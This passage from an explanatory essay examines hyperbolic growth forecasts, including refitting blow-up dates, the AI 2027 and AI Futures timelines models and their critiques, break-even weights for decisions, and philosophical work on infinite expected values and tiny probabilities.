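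A forecaster who finds the quantity below the hyperbola can fit a new hyperbola with a later date. Suppose the quantity really follows the exponential curve of the running example. Every few years, the forecaster keeps B at 0.4 and the starting value at 1, and adjusts the blow-up date T so that the curve passes through the latest observation. Setting (1 − t/T)^(−2.5) equal to e^(0.25t) gives

T = t/(1 − e^(−0.1t))

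| Year of the refit | New blow-up date | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | year 12.7 | 7.7 |
| 10 | year 15.8 | 5.8 |
| 20 | year 23.1 | 3.1 |
| 30 | year 31.6 | 1.6 |

The forecast always predicts the blow-up, and sooner each time, but it never happens. The error is visible in the earlier data, where the curve fitted in year 20 gives 4.1 for year 10 instead of the actual 12.2. A forecaster who checks only the latest value will miss this error, which scoring each new curve against the whole series would reveal.

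Allowing B to change makes the problem harder to see. With B = 0.01 and initial growth of 25% a year, the blow-up is 400 years away and the curve is almost exponential for decades. No data from those decades could refute the curve, but it also no longer supports any warning about the near future.

The population forecasts have moved in a similar way. If we keep von Foerster's other constants and choose the blow-up date to match the actual population, the 2023 figure gives 2046 and the October 2026 figure gives 2049. The date has been moving later by about 0.8 years per year.

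Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, tried blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko reports that the best-fitting exponents, which correspond to 1/B, were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, so a small change in the exponent was enough to move the date by 20 years. Yakovenko got his own date of 2030 by adding the later data and changing the formula so that the population peaks in that year instead of becoming infinite. His predicted peak is 8.23 billion. TechSpot's figure of 8.3 billion is already slightly higher, though Yakovenko used World Bank counts, which run a little below the UN's.

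It is normal to change a model after it fails, but forecasters shouldn't give the new version the old one's full weight. Suppose a forecaster initially gives the hyperbolic curve a 20% probability, with 18 percentage points on blow-up dates between year 8 and year 18 and 2 on later dates. If year 18 arrives without a blow-up, only the 2 points remain, and the curve's probability falls to 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%. Moving the whole 20% to later dates would make a blow-up on those dates about eight times as probable as it should be.

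For this to work, the forecaster has to record in advance both the distribution of dates and the levels that each curve predicts along the way. Roodman's curve puts world product at $500 trillion in 2037. If output keeps doubling every 19 years, as it did between 2000 and 2019, it will be about $143 trillion by then. Refitting the hyperbola to that figure with s and B unchanged would move the blow-up from 2047 to about 2056. The new curve should get only the weight that the forecaster originally gave to dates that late.

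## How much do published AI forecasts depend on this curve?

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated when an AI company would build a "superhuman coder" and put nearly half its weight on a hyperbolic curve. It defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers.

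The simpler of their two models extends the time horizon until it is long enough for such a system. It starts in April 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland's threshold is 10 years of human work and Jurkovic's is a month and a half, both with very wide margins. Each run of the model follows one of three curves:

| Curve | Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight |
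|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | the same time | 45% | 50% |
| Superexponential | 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Subexponential | 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% |

### From shrinking doublings to a hyperbola

The 10% rule looks harmless, but it produces a blow-up date. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The first n doublings together take

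t = T + 0.9T + ... + 0.9^(n−1)·T = T × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1. With T = 4.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

To get the time horizon on a given date, solve for 0.9^n, which equals 1 − t/45, and take logarithms to find n. Starting from H0, the horizon after n doublings is H0 × 2^n, so

H = H0 × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where −6.58 is log(2)/log(0.9). This is a hyperbolic curve with B = 1/6.58, or about 0.15, and each doubling of the horizon raises its growth rate by 11%. Counting from April 2025, it reaches infinity in January 2029. The starting horizon and the threshold play no part in that date.

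The table shows how many months each curve needs to reach a given horizon, in years of 2,000 working hours.

| Time horizon | Exponential | Superexponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 | 29 | 71 |
| 10 years | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| 1 trillion years | 238 | 44.8 | 6,900 |

Lifland and Jurkovic give the first doubling time a lognormal distribution, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2.5 and 9 months. The time horizon then has an 80% chance of reaching infinity between 25 and 90 months after the start. There is no earliest date at which this can happen, so the mean time horizon is infinite from the first day. The published results don't show this because the model outputs only crossing dates.

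### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal worked out this formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast's write-up had described it only in words. For 2030, the formula gave a time horizon of the complex number −2542 − 11372i, because 2030 comes after the curve reaches infinity.

A Reddit user also ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would take another 13 years on the exponential curve, but on the hyperbolic curve all the doublings, old and new, still fit within 45 months.

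titotal also objected that every superexponential run used exactly 10%, with no uncertainty about a number that strongly affects the result. Two other curves, each with three adjustable constants, showed how little the data could help. One kept the AI 2027 formula but had a first doubling of 0.3855 years and made each doubling 8.38% quicker, which puts the blow-up 4.6 years after the start. The other sped up without reaching infinity. They fitted METR's measurements almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

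To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which measurements to trust, but endorsed none of them. The table shows when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
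| Exponential at the pace of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Superexponential but always finite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. Using the higher threshold delays the exponential curves' dates by two to four years, but the hyperbolic curves' dates by six months at most. The mid-2026 dates have already proved wrong as forecasts of a superhuman coder. In August 2026, AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, was still forecasting when a somewhat weaker milestone would arrive.

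### The case for easier doublings

A complex number for 2030 does not by itself discredit the forecast, because the model follows the curve only up to the threshold, as titotal acknowledged. The curve reaches Lifland's threshold of ten years eight months before it reaches infinity. It is harder to explain why doublings should get easier at all.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives two main reasons. The first is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, even if some problems were still too hard for it. If developers can build such a system with finite computing power and research, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite point, which an exponential curve never does.

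An infinite horizon requires the success rate to stay above 80% however long the task is. titotal doubted that it would, and the original forecast included the caveat that a success rate that keeps falling with length would give a finite horizon. The reply uses the example of human coders sped up 100 times. If they could make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and recognise a success, a 2% chance per attempt would give them an 87% chance overall. Their horizon would be infinite if the chance per attempt never fell below about 1.6% on longer tasks. Lifland thinks this is likely but not certain for a superhuman system.

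The other reason is that longer tasks depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting work into parts and noticing mistakes. A system that improves at these skills can use them repeatedly throughout a project. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the effect has already begun for software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI system can keep finding and fixing its own errors.

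titotal found this implausible for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. The 10% rule is also quite specific. It implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes only about 60% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland's own experience of coding suggested that doublings become much easier only somewhere between weeks and months, so that the formula speeds up too early. Lifland kept it because other functions of similar simplicity fitted no better.

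Both arguments support eventual superexponential growth. The argument from infinite horizons also supports a blow-up, but it doesn't establish when the speedup begins or whether 10% is the right rate.

### What the 15-nanosecond run shows

According to the reply, anyone who lowers the starting horizon, as this experiment does, should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier because AI systems become more capable, the next doubling should be much harder from a 15-nanosecond horizon than from a 15-minute one.

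In the earlier notation, the growth rate is s·y^B. The Reddit user kept the initial growth rate fixed while lowering y, which means raising s. Keeping s and B fixed instead makes the first doubling take about 16 years and puts the blow-up 163 years away. So the starting horizon does matter if the curve is a stable law relating growth to capability.

This answers the charge of absurdity, but the forecast is still sensitive to the first doubling time, which Lifland and Jurkovic estimated separately, using a few recent systems. The time until the blow-up is ten times the first doubling time, so an error of one month in the estimate moves the blow-up by ten months.

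AI Futures Project accepted other criticisms in its reply. titotal had shown that the superexponential curve, combined with the model's assumptions about faster research, fitted past time horizons badly when run backwards. AI Futures Project traced most of the mismatch to a programming error. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted well and the exponential curve fitted worse. The project attributes much of the good fit to luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

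titotal also found that a widely shared chart, captioned as showing doublings that each get 15% easier, did not come from the model. According to the reply, the original chart's formula made the logarithm of the horizon rise in line with e^(0.395·t^1.15). That curve is superexponential but finite on every date, so readers saw a curve without the blow-up that its caption implied.

### Which corrections moved the date

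After these criticisms and others from Peter Johnson, the median of Lifland's simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, as described earlier. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the change had little to do with the hyperbolic curve. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each revision on the median, including those to their second model:

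| Revision | Simpler model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research on software | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Starting share of progress due to software | 2 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Growth of research staff and computing power | no change | 6 months later |
| When superexponential growth begins | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about the 10% | 1 month later | 1 month later |

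These effects are approximate and don't add up exactly, because each comes from a separate set of 5,000 simulations. The two revisions to the curve account for about six months in the simpler model and have no net effect in the second.

Another nine months came from the programming error, which affected how much AI speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In the model, research speeds up from 1.1 times its normal pace to 8.5 times. Lifland meant the excess over 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway through. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives 3.06.

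This faster research makes even the "exponential" curve superexponential in calendar time. In the original version of the second model, titotal found that removing the research speedup moved Lifland's median four years later. So even with no weight on the hyperbolic curve, that forecast would still have included accelerating progress.

### Changing only the weight

A simplified version of Lifland's forecast isolates the effect of the weight given to the superexponential curve. It keeps the three curves, the ten-year threshold and the uncertainty about the first doubling time. It leaves out the research speed-up and smaller adjustments, so its dates are much later than the published ones. Any weight taken from the superexponential curve goes to the exponential one.

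| Weight on the superexponential curve | Ten-year horizon by the end of 2027 | Median date | 90% quantile of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 21% | December 2029 | 2037 |
| 20% | 12% | January 2031 | 2038 |
| 0% | 5% | September 2031 | 2038 |

The probability of an early arrival changes most, by a factor of four. The median moves by 21 months. The late end of the forecast hardly moves relative to how far away it is, because it depends mainly on the slower curves.

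The superexponential curve has less effect when the threshold is lower. With Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half, removing that forecaster's 40% weight on the curve lowers the probability by the end of 2027 from 38% to 25%.

The second model, which Lifland preferred, uses the curve over an even shorter range. It starts when AI systems reach a high score on a set of research tasks, with a horizon of roughly 2.5 hours, and stops extending the horizon at about 100 hours. With a three-month doubling time, the exponential curve covers that range in 16 months and the superexponential one in 13. The model then adds about two years for other obstacles, such as large codebases and work without clear feedback. As titotal noted, the curve's weight has little effect on this model's forecast.

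Forecasts of the time horizon itself are far more sensitive to this curve's weight. In the simplified version, the 90% quantile of the horizon becomes infinite in October 2027 if the weight is 45% and in January 2029 if it is 20%. If the weight is below 10%, the quantile never becomes infinite.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one in which doublings no longer depend directly on calendar time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

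The new model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power developers would need to train an equally capable system using the methods of a fixed reference date. Effective compute therefore rises with better methods as well as with more chips. The first doubling of the time horizon takes some number of tenfold increases in effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many as the one before. The curve is exponential if d is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite level of effective compute if d is below 1.

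The median estimate of d was 0.92. At that value, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the increase in effective compute needed for the first doubling. The date depends on how fast effective compute grows, and a shortage of chips would delay it. Since the median is below 1, more than half of the probability is on hyperbolic curves. If the model extended these curves past the threshold, even the median time horizon would eventually be infinite.

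To see how much d matters, return to the simpler calendar version, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and a threshold of ten years:

| d | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | never |
| 0.95 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.92 | 42 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 28 | 30 |

One user of the new model's website set d to 1 and got a forecast of 2042 for the automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads many of these forecasts with Lifland, had a median of late 2029 around the time of that run. The two forecasts may use different settings elsewhere in the model, but the 12-year gap is far larger than the effect of the weight in the 2025 models.

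*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that the data cannot distinguish exponential from superexponential growth, so they offer little help in choosing d. METR (2026) warned in January that the model was "highly sensitive" to this parameter. METR added that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects need collaboration, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean in practice.

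The new model gave dates three to five years later than the old one, even though AI Futures Project had become more confident in superexponential growth. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes much of the delay to smaller speed-ups of research before AI fully automates coding. A reader who compared only the published dates might have thought the group had become less confident in the hyperbolic curve.

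### What shortened the forecasts in 2026

The first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), came in April. It moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The update added newly tested systems, switched to METR's revised measurements and shortened the estimates of the current doubling time, in Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

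None of the reasons they list is a change in d, but d affects how much these changes matter. In the calendar version above, lowering the threshold from three years to one brings the date forward by seven months on the exponential curve, but by only about two when d is 0.92. A shorter first doubling brings every date forward in proportion, whatever d is, so going from 5.5 months to 4 cuts the wait by 27%.

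In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reduced the model's reliance on the time horizon. It named two "huge weaknesses" of that measure: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the horizon's growth will be. It added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The final forecast is a mixture of the three, with the most weight on uplift.

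A simple version of the uplift forecast works without a curve that reaches infinity. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

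This forecast is itself very uncertain. Replacing the current uplift of 2 with 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, moves the date to spring 2030. Using 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, moves it to autumn 2027. But people can at least roughly measure today's uplift, while d describes doublings that nobody has yet observed.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that all three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods, though the authors tried not to look at the results while choosing. The overall forecasts became only slightly earlier.

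The large change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

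Their new forecasts concern a later milestone, an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers. Most of them do not extrapolate the time horizon. One method extrapolates the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and gives late 2027. Another uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It assumes that each extra point multiplies AI's effect on research by a larger factor than the last point did, and gives July or December 2027, depending on how much automation there was a year earlier. This growth is superexponential but stays finite at every score.

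Lifland and colleagues also left the existing AI Futures Model's parameter distributions unchanged and selected the simulated paths on which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. On those paths, the median date for AI replacing human researchers was February 2027. The dates were later when the paths also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this ruled out many of the paths on which the speed-up was growing fastest.

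The time horizon's curve presumably still influences some of these paths, but the selection favours fast paths regardless of what made them fast. The selection also depends heavily on a model in which the observed speed-up was very unlikely. If METR's estimate is right, the model may have been wrong about how automation affects research, and keeping only its fastest paths would not correct that. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error, including wrong parameters and a wrong structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

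## When should a small weight decide what to do?

Two forecasters may give the hyperbolic curve weights of 5% and 20% and be unable to settle the disagreement with the data. They may still agree on what to do, because a decision often depends only on whether the weight exceeds some threshold.

### A finite loss from an infinite forecast

Suppose a company runs a computer network whose traffic starts at 1 and follows one of the two curves in the running example. If it follows the curve that reaches infinity, the blow-up date is equally likely to fall anywhere between year 8 and year 18. The network fails if traffic passes 1,000, which would cost the company $500 million. Strengthening the network now would cost $10 million and prevent the failure. The company will replace the network in year 13 in any case.

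The mean forecast for traffic in year 13 is infinite, whatever positive weight the hyperbolic curve has. The expected loss is finite, because the company loses the same $500 million whether traffic reaches 1,001 or infinity. It should act when

w × F(t) × (loss avoided) > cost

With a weight of 5% and F(13) = 50%, the left side is $12.5 million, so the work is worth its price.

F(t) is slightly lower than the chance of a failure under the hyperbolic curve, because paths that blow up soon after year 13 pass 1,000 before then. The chance of a failure is 59%, which raises the expected saving to $14.7 million. The exponential curve reaches only 25.8 by year 13, which is too low to threaten the network.

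The expected loss would be infinite again if the loss grew without limit, for example if every unit of traffic caused another dollar of damage. A company's own losses are limited because it can't lose more than it owns. Anyone who calculates an infinite expected loss should check whether the damage would keep growing before arguing about the weight.

### The break-even weight

The break-even weight is the weight at which acting and not acting are equally good:

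break-even weight = cost / (probability of the loss under the hyperbolic curve × loss avoided)

In the example it is 10/(0.59 × 500), or 3.4%. The table shows how it changes with the price of the work and the year the company replaces the network.

| Network replaced in | Work costs $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 0.7% | 7.5% | 37% |
| Year 13 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 17% |
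| Year 16 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 11% |

Forecasters with weights of 5% and 20% would both pay to protect the network until year 13 if the work cost $1 million or $10 million, but they would disagree if it cost $50 million. Of these three prices, $50 million is the only one at which the weight is worth arguing about. If the work cost more than $294 million, no weight could justify it.

This makes the break-even weight easier to defend than any single estimate of w. The company can calculate it from costs and losses that it knows fairly well, and readers can compare it with their own opinion of the curve. But it depends on the assumed blow-up dates, which should appear beside it. If the blow-up could come at any time between year 8 and year 28, the break-even weight would double from 3.4%.

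When the other curves can also cause the loss, the formula becomes

break-even weight = (cost/loss avoided − p) / (h − p)

where h is the probability of the loss under the hyperbolic curve and p is its probability under the alternatives. If the exponential forecast gave the network a 1% chance of failing, the break-even weight would fall to 1.7%. At 2%, the work would be worth its price even with no weight on the hyperbolic curve.

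The same formula works for the AI forecasts. In the simplified version of Lifland's 2025 forecast, the chance of a ten-year time horizon by the end of 2027 was 5% with no weight on the superexponential curve and 21% with a weight of 45%. Each percentage point of weight adds about 0.36 points to that chance. If a precaution is worth taking once the chance reaches 10%, the break-even weight is about 14%. Lifland and Jurkovic chose weights of 45% and 40%, so they could have halved them without changing that decision.

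### What infinite consumption is worth

Some outcomes have no obvious threshold. If the growing quantity is consumption, more is always better, and the value of an infinite amount depends on the utility function.

Power utility with a risk aversion of 2 gives u = −1/c, so infinite consumption is worth 0. In year 10 of the running example, consumption on the exponential path is 12.2, which is worth −0.082. Replacing that path with a 5% chance of infinity and a 95% chance of the same path raises expected utility by 5% of 0.082, or about 0.004. Someone with this utility function would give up at most 5% of their consumption on the exponential path to get that chance. A 5% chance of falling back to the starting level of 1 would lower expected utility by eleven times as much.

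With logarithmic or linear utility, infinite consumption has infinite utility. Any positive weight on the hyperbolic curve then makes expected utility infinite, and a person who maximised expected utility would give up almost everything for the smallest chance of infinite consumption.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies this difference to the question of how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes consumption infinite. He gives death a utility of zero and adds a constant to the utility function so that life is worth living. He sets the constant so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which roughly matches US estimates of $250,000 for the year of life and $40,000 for the consumption.

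With a risk aversion of 2, today's consumption is then worth 6 a year and infinite consumption is worth 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, people should accept an extinction risk of up to one in seven, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth 6. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide part of the gain anyway. With the discount and death rates that Jones assumes, that growth halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

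| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk for 10% growth a year | For infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

If people's risk aversion is 1 or less, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get infinite consumption. Jones understandably finds this unappealing.

His calculation assumes that infinite consumption is certain if people survive. If it instead has a 5% chance, and growth otherwise stays at 2%, the acceptable extinction risk drops from 7.1% to about 0.4% with a risk aversion of 2. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk remains 100%, even if the chance were one in a million. The model weight only affects the decision if utility has an upper limit.

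Even when the value of consumption is limited, other benefits can raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to 30%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. When Jones also discounts the future much less, the figure exceeds 90%. He notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people would consider extinction worse.

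### Millner on the dismal theorem

The utility function −1/c has an upper limit but falls without limit as consumption c approaches zero, which produces the infinity in Weitzman's dismal theorem. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorts the objections to the theorem into three groups and concludes that only the objection to the utility function succeeds.

The first group includes the earlier objection that only an infinitesimal transfer of consumption to the future has an infinite price. Millner replies that this assumes people can transfer consumption with certainty, whereas cutting emissions only changes the odds. One simple model assumes that consumption falls with the square of warming, and that the probability density of extreme warming falls at the same rate whatever people do. In that model, once risk aversion exceeds 1.5, average utility is infinitely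 negative however much people cut emissions.

The second group denies that the probabilities have heavy tails. Millner accepts that physics may limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. But the usual damage formulas keep consumption above zero even at temperatures that would boil blood. If consumption actually falls to zero at some lower temperature, and the planet has any chance of reaching it, the result is infinite again.

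Millner suggests a utility function that adds a constant, a, to consumption, c, before applying the power. With a risk aversion parameter of 2, utility is −1/(c + a), which equals −1/a when consumption is zero and approaches 0 as consumption grows without limit. Both limits are finite, so average utility exists for any distribution of consumption.

Weitzman had objected that a bound like this just replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large number. Millner tested this with a very heavy-tailed forecast. Raising the constant from 0.001 to 1 changed the price of a sure unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, which supports Weitzman's objection. Above about 1, however, the price hardly changed.

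Millner also cites a theorem that if utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events never change which of two policies is better. But how improbable they must be depends on the bound. If the worst outcome is a billion times as bad as the difference between the policies, an event with a probability of one in a billion can still reverse the ranking.

Ikefuji and colleagues put two utility functions suited to heavy tails into a climate-economy model and found that the best policies were finite and changed little when the inputs changed slightly. Greater uncertainty led to more investment but less spending on cutting emissions, so a heavier tail does not automatically justify more protection against the danger that causes it.

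Choosing the function is still an ethical problem. Millner shows that even if every person's utility is bounded, total utility can be infinitely negative when the population includes a few people with extreme enough aversion to risk. A disaster that brought consumption close to zero would also kill most people, and a formula for consumption per person does not measure the harm of those deaths.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

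Bounded utility is plausible for consumption, because a second million dollars changes a person's life less than the first. It is harder to accept for lives saved. Saving a second thousand people seems as good as saving the first thousand, so the value at stake may have no upper limit.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how difficult it is to decide when a small probability should determine a choice. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die that night.

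Suppose a person's preferences are consistent, so that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. They must then either accept every such gamble or refuse some trade that offers vastly more for a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call the first policy reckless and the second timid, and find serious problems with both.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends the reckless view that a tiny chance of enormous value can decide a choice. He compares spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life with spending it on research that has a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He argues that people who always refuse the long shot face a worse problem, because their ranking of two actions can depend on events that neither action affects, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. If value has an upper limit, for instance, good lives in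 the distant past may have used up most of it, leaving little value in helping anyone now. He also distrusts the intuition against long shots, citing a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, likewise argues that rejecting all such gambles means giving up a very plausible principle. He adds that the case for taking them needs much more contentious assumptions.

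The St. Petersburg game shows the problem with the reckless policy most clearly. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each flip. The average prize is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. A person who follows the average would swap any prize they had won for a ticket to play again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the problem as contagious because any positive chance that someone will honour the offer gives it an infinite expected value. A hyperbolic curve has the same effect if its benefits are unlimited. Options with a 5% and a 50% chance of infinite benefit then have the same infinite average, so the average can't show that the second is better.

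Timid policies also have strange results. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is already close to the upper limit of value. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives 10 billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A timid person may refuse to exchange it for a toss that gives 10^80 years on heads but adds one second of misery on tails.

Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues for rounding them down to zero, because maximising expected utility can needlessly leave people, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". This matches how most people treat remote dangers, but the result depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. With a 10% weight on the hyperbolic curve and blow-up dates spread evenly over ten years, each day has a probability of about one in 37,000. A person who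 ignored everything below one in 10,000 would ignore every day, and so the whole 10%. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) examines this difficulty of deciding which small probabilities to keep.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the distribution, up to a fixed total probability. The repaired rule keeps the 10%, but its cutoff is sharp, so creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the limit is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

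One can also accept that some choices have no expected value. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek illustrated this with their Pasadena game. A player again flips a coin until it lands heads, but the payoffs alternate between gains and losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. The sum of these terms approaches 0.69 in that order and 0.35 if two losses follow each gain. Other orders can give any total. Because nothing in the game makes one order correct, it has no expected value.

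If a blow-up in a growth forecast could bring either unlimited benefit or unlimited harm, the expected value is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no value. This is true even if the benefit is more likely, say with a 3% chance against a 2% chance of the harm. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, considers the possibility that every practical option has an undefined expected value, so that expected value can't rank any of them.

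Leaving the value undefined avoids inventing an answer, but people still have to choose. They can often compare the options on each path, then average the differences. A St. Petersburg game that always pays one extra unit is better than the ordinary game, though both have infinite averages. Similarly, strengthening the network changes the company's position by at most $500 million on any path, so the average difference is finite, even if a blow-up would also have unlimited effects that the company can't influence.

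### Five per cent and one in a trillion

A 5% weight raises few of these difficulties. People insure their houses against risks far below 5%, and the network was worth protecting at that weight even without enormous stakes. Any sensible rule for ignoring small probabilities would keep a 5% weight, so the mean would still be infinite. A forecaster who wants a finite answer needs to limit the stakes.

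In the lognormal example, by contrast, the chance of a blow-up within the first year was only 1.5 in a trillion if the hyperbolic curve was right. With a 5% weight on that curve, protecting the network against a blow-up would save far less than a cent on average. The loss would have to be about a million times the world's annual economic output to justify spending $10 million on protection. Someone with ordinary losses would therefore be affected by the 5% weight rather than by the possible blow-up.

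We can also partly test a 5% judgement against evidence. If a forecaster gives 5% to each of 100 unrelated claims and 30 of them come true, 5% was too low. Nobody can build up a comparable record for one in a trillion, and that number comes entirely from the formula for the tail.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such numbers deserve little trust. A report that puts a disaster at one in a billion gives its probability only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

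P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it.

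Roodman's hyperbolic model gave a 1 in 10^69 chance that world product would never explode. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong matters far more than that.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and a forecaster could set a model's weight by estimating each part separately. The forecaster might give a 50% chance that larger economies cause faster growth, a 20% chance that, if so, the power law holds up to the threshold, and a 95% chance that the code is correct. Multiplying these gives a weight of 9.5%. The inputs are still guesses, but critics can see which one they disagree with.

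The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the curve. Suppose a forecaster gives the curve a 20% weight, then hears an argument that hyperbolic growth is impossible. If the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the curve would keep its 20% weight if it were, the weight falls to 2%. Reducing the weight to one in a trillion would require an argument with almost no chance of error.

An argument for dismissing the curve also has to address the right claim. A proof that traffic can't become infinite does not show that it will stop growing before it reaches 1,000, where the network fails.

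This doesn't justify giving every alarming curve a substantial weight. The probability that an argument is flawed has to cover all the ways the truth could differ from its conclusion, including slower growth. Ord and colleagues also note that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It prevents forecasters from treating a number like one in a trillion as settled, but it helps little in choosing between 5% and 10%.

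### Choosing without agreeing on the weight

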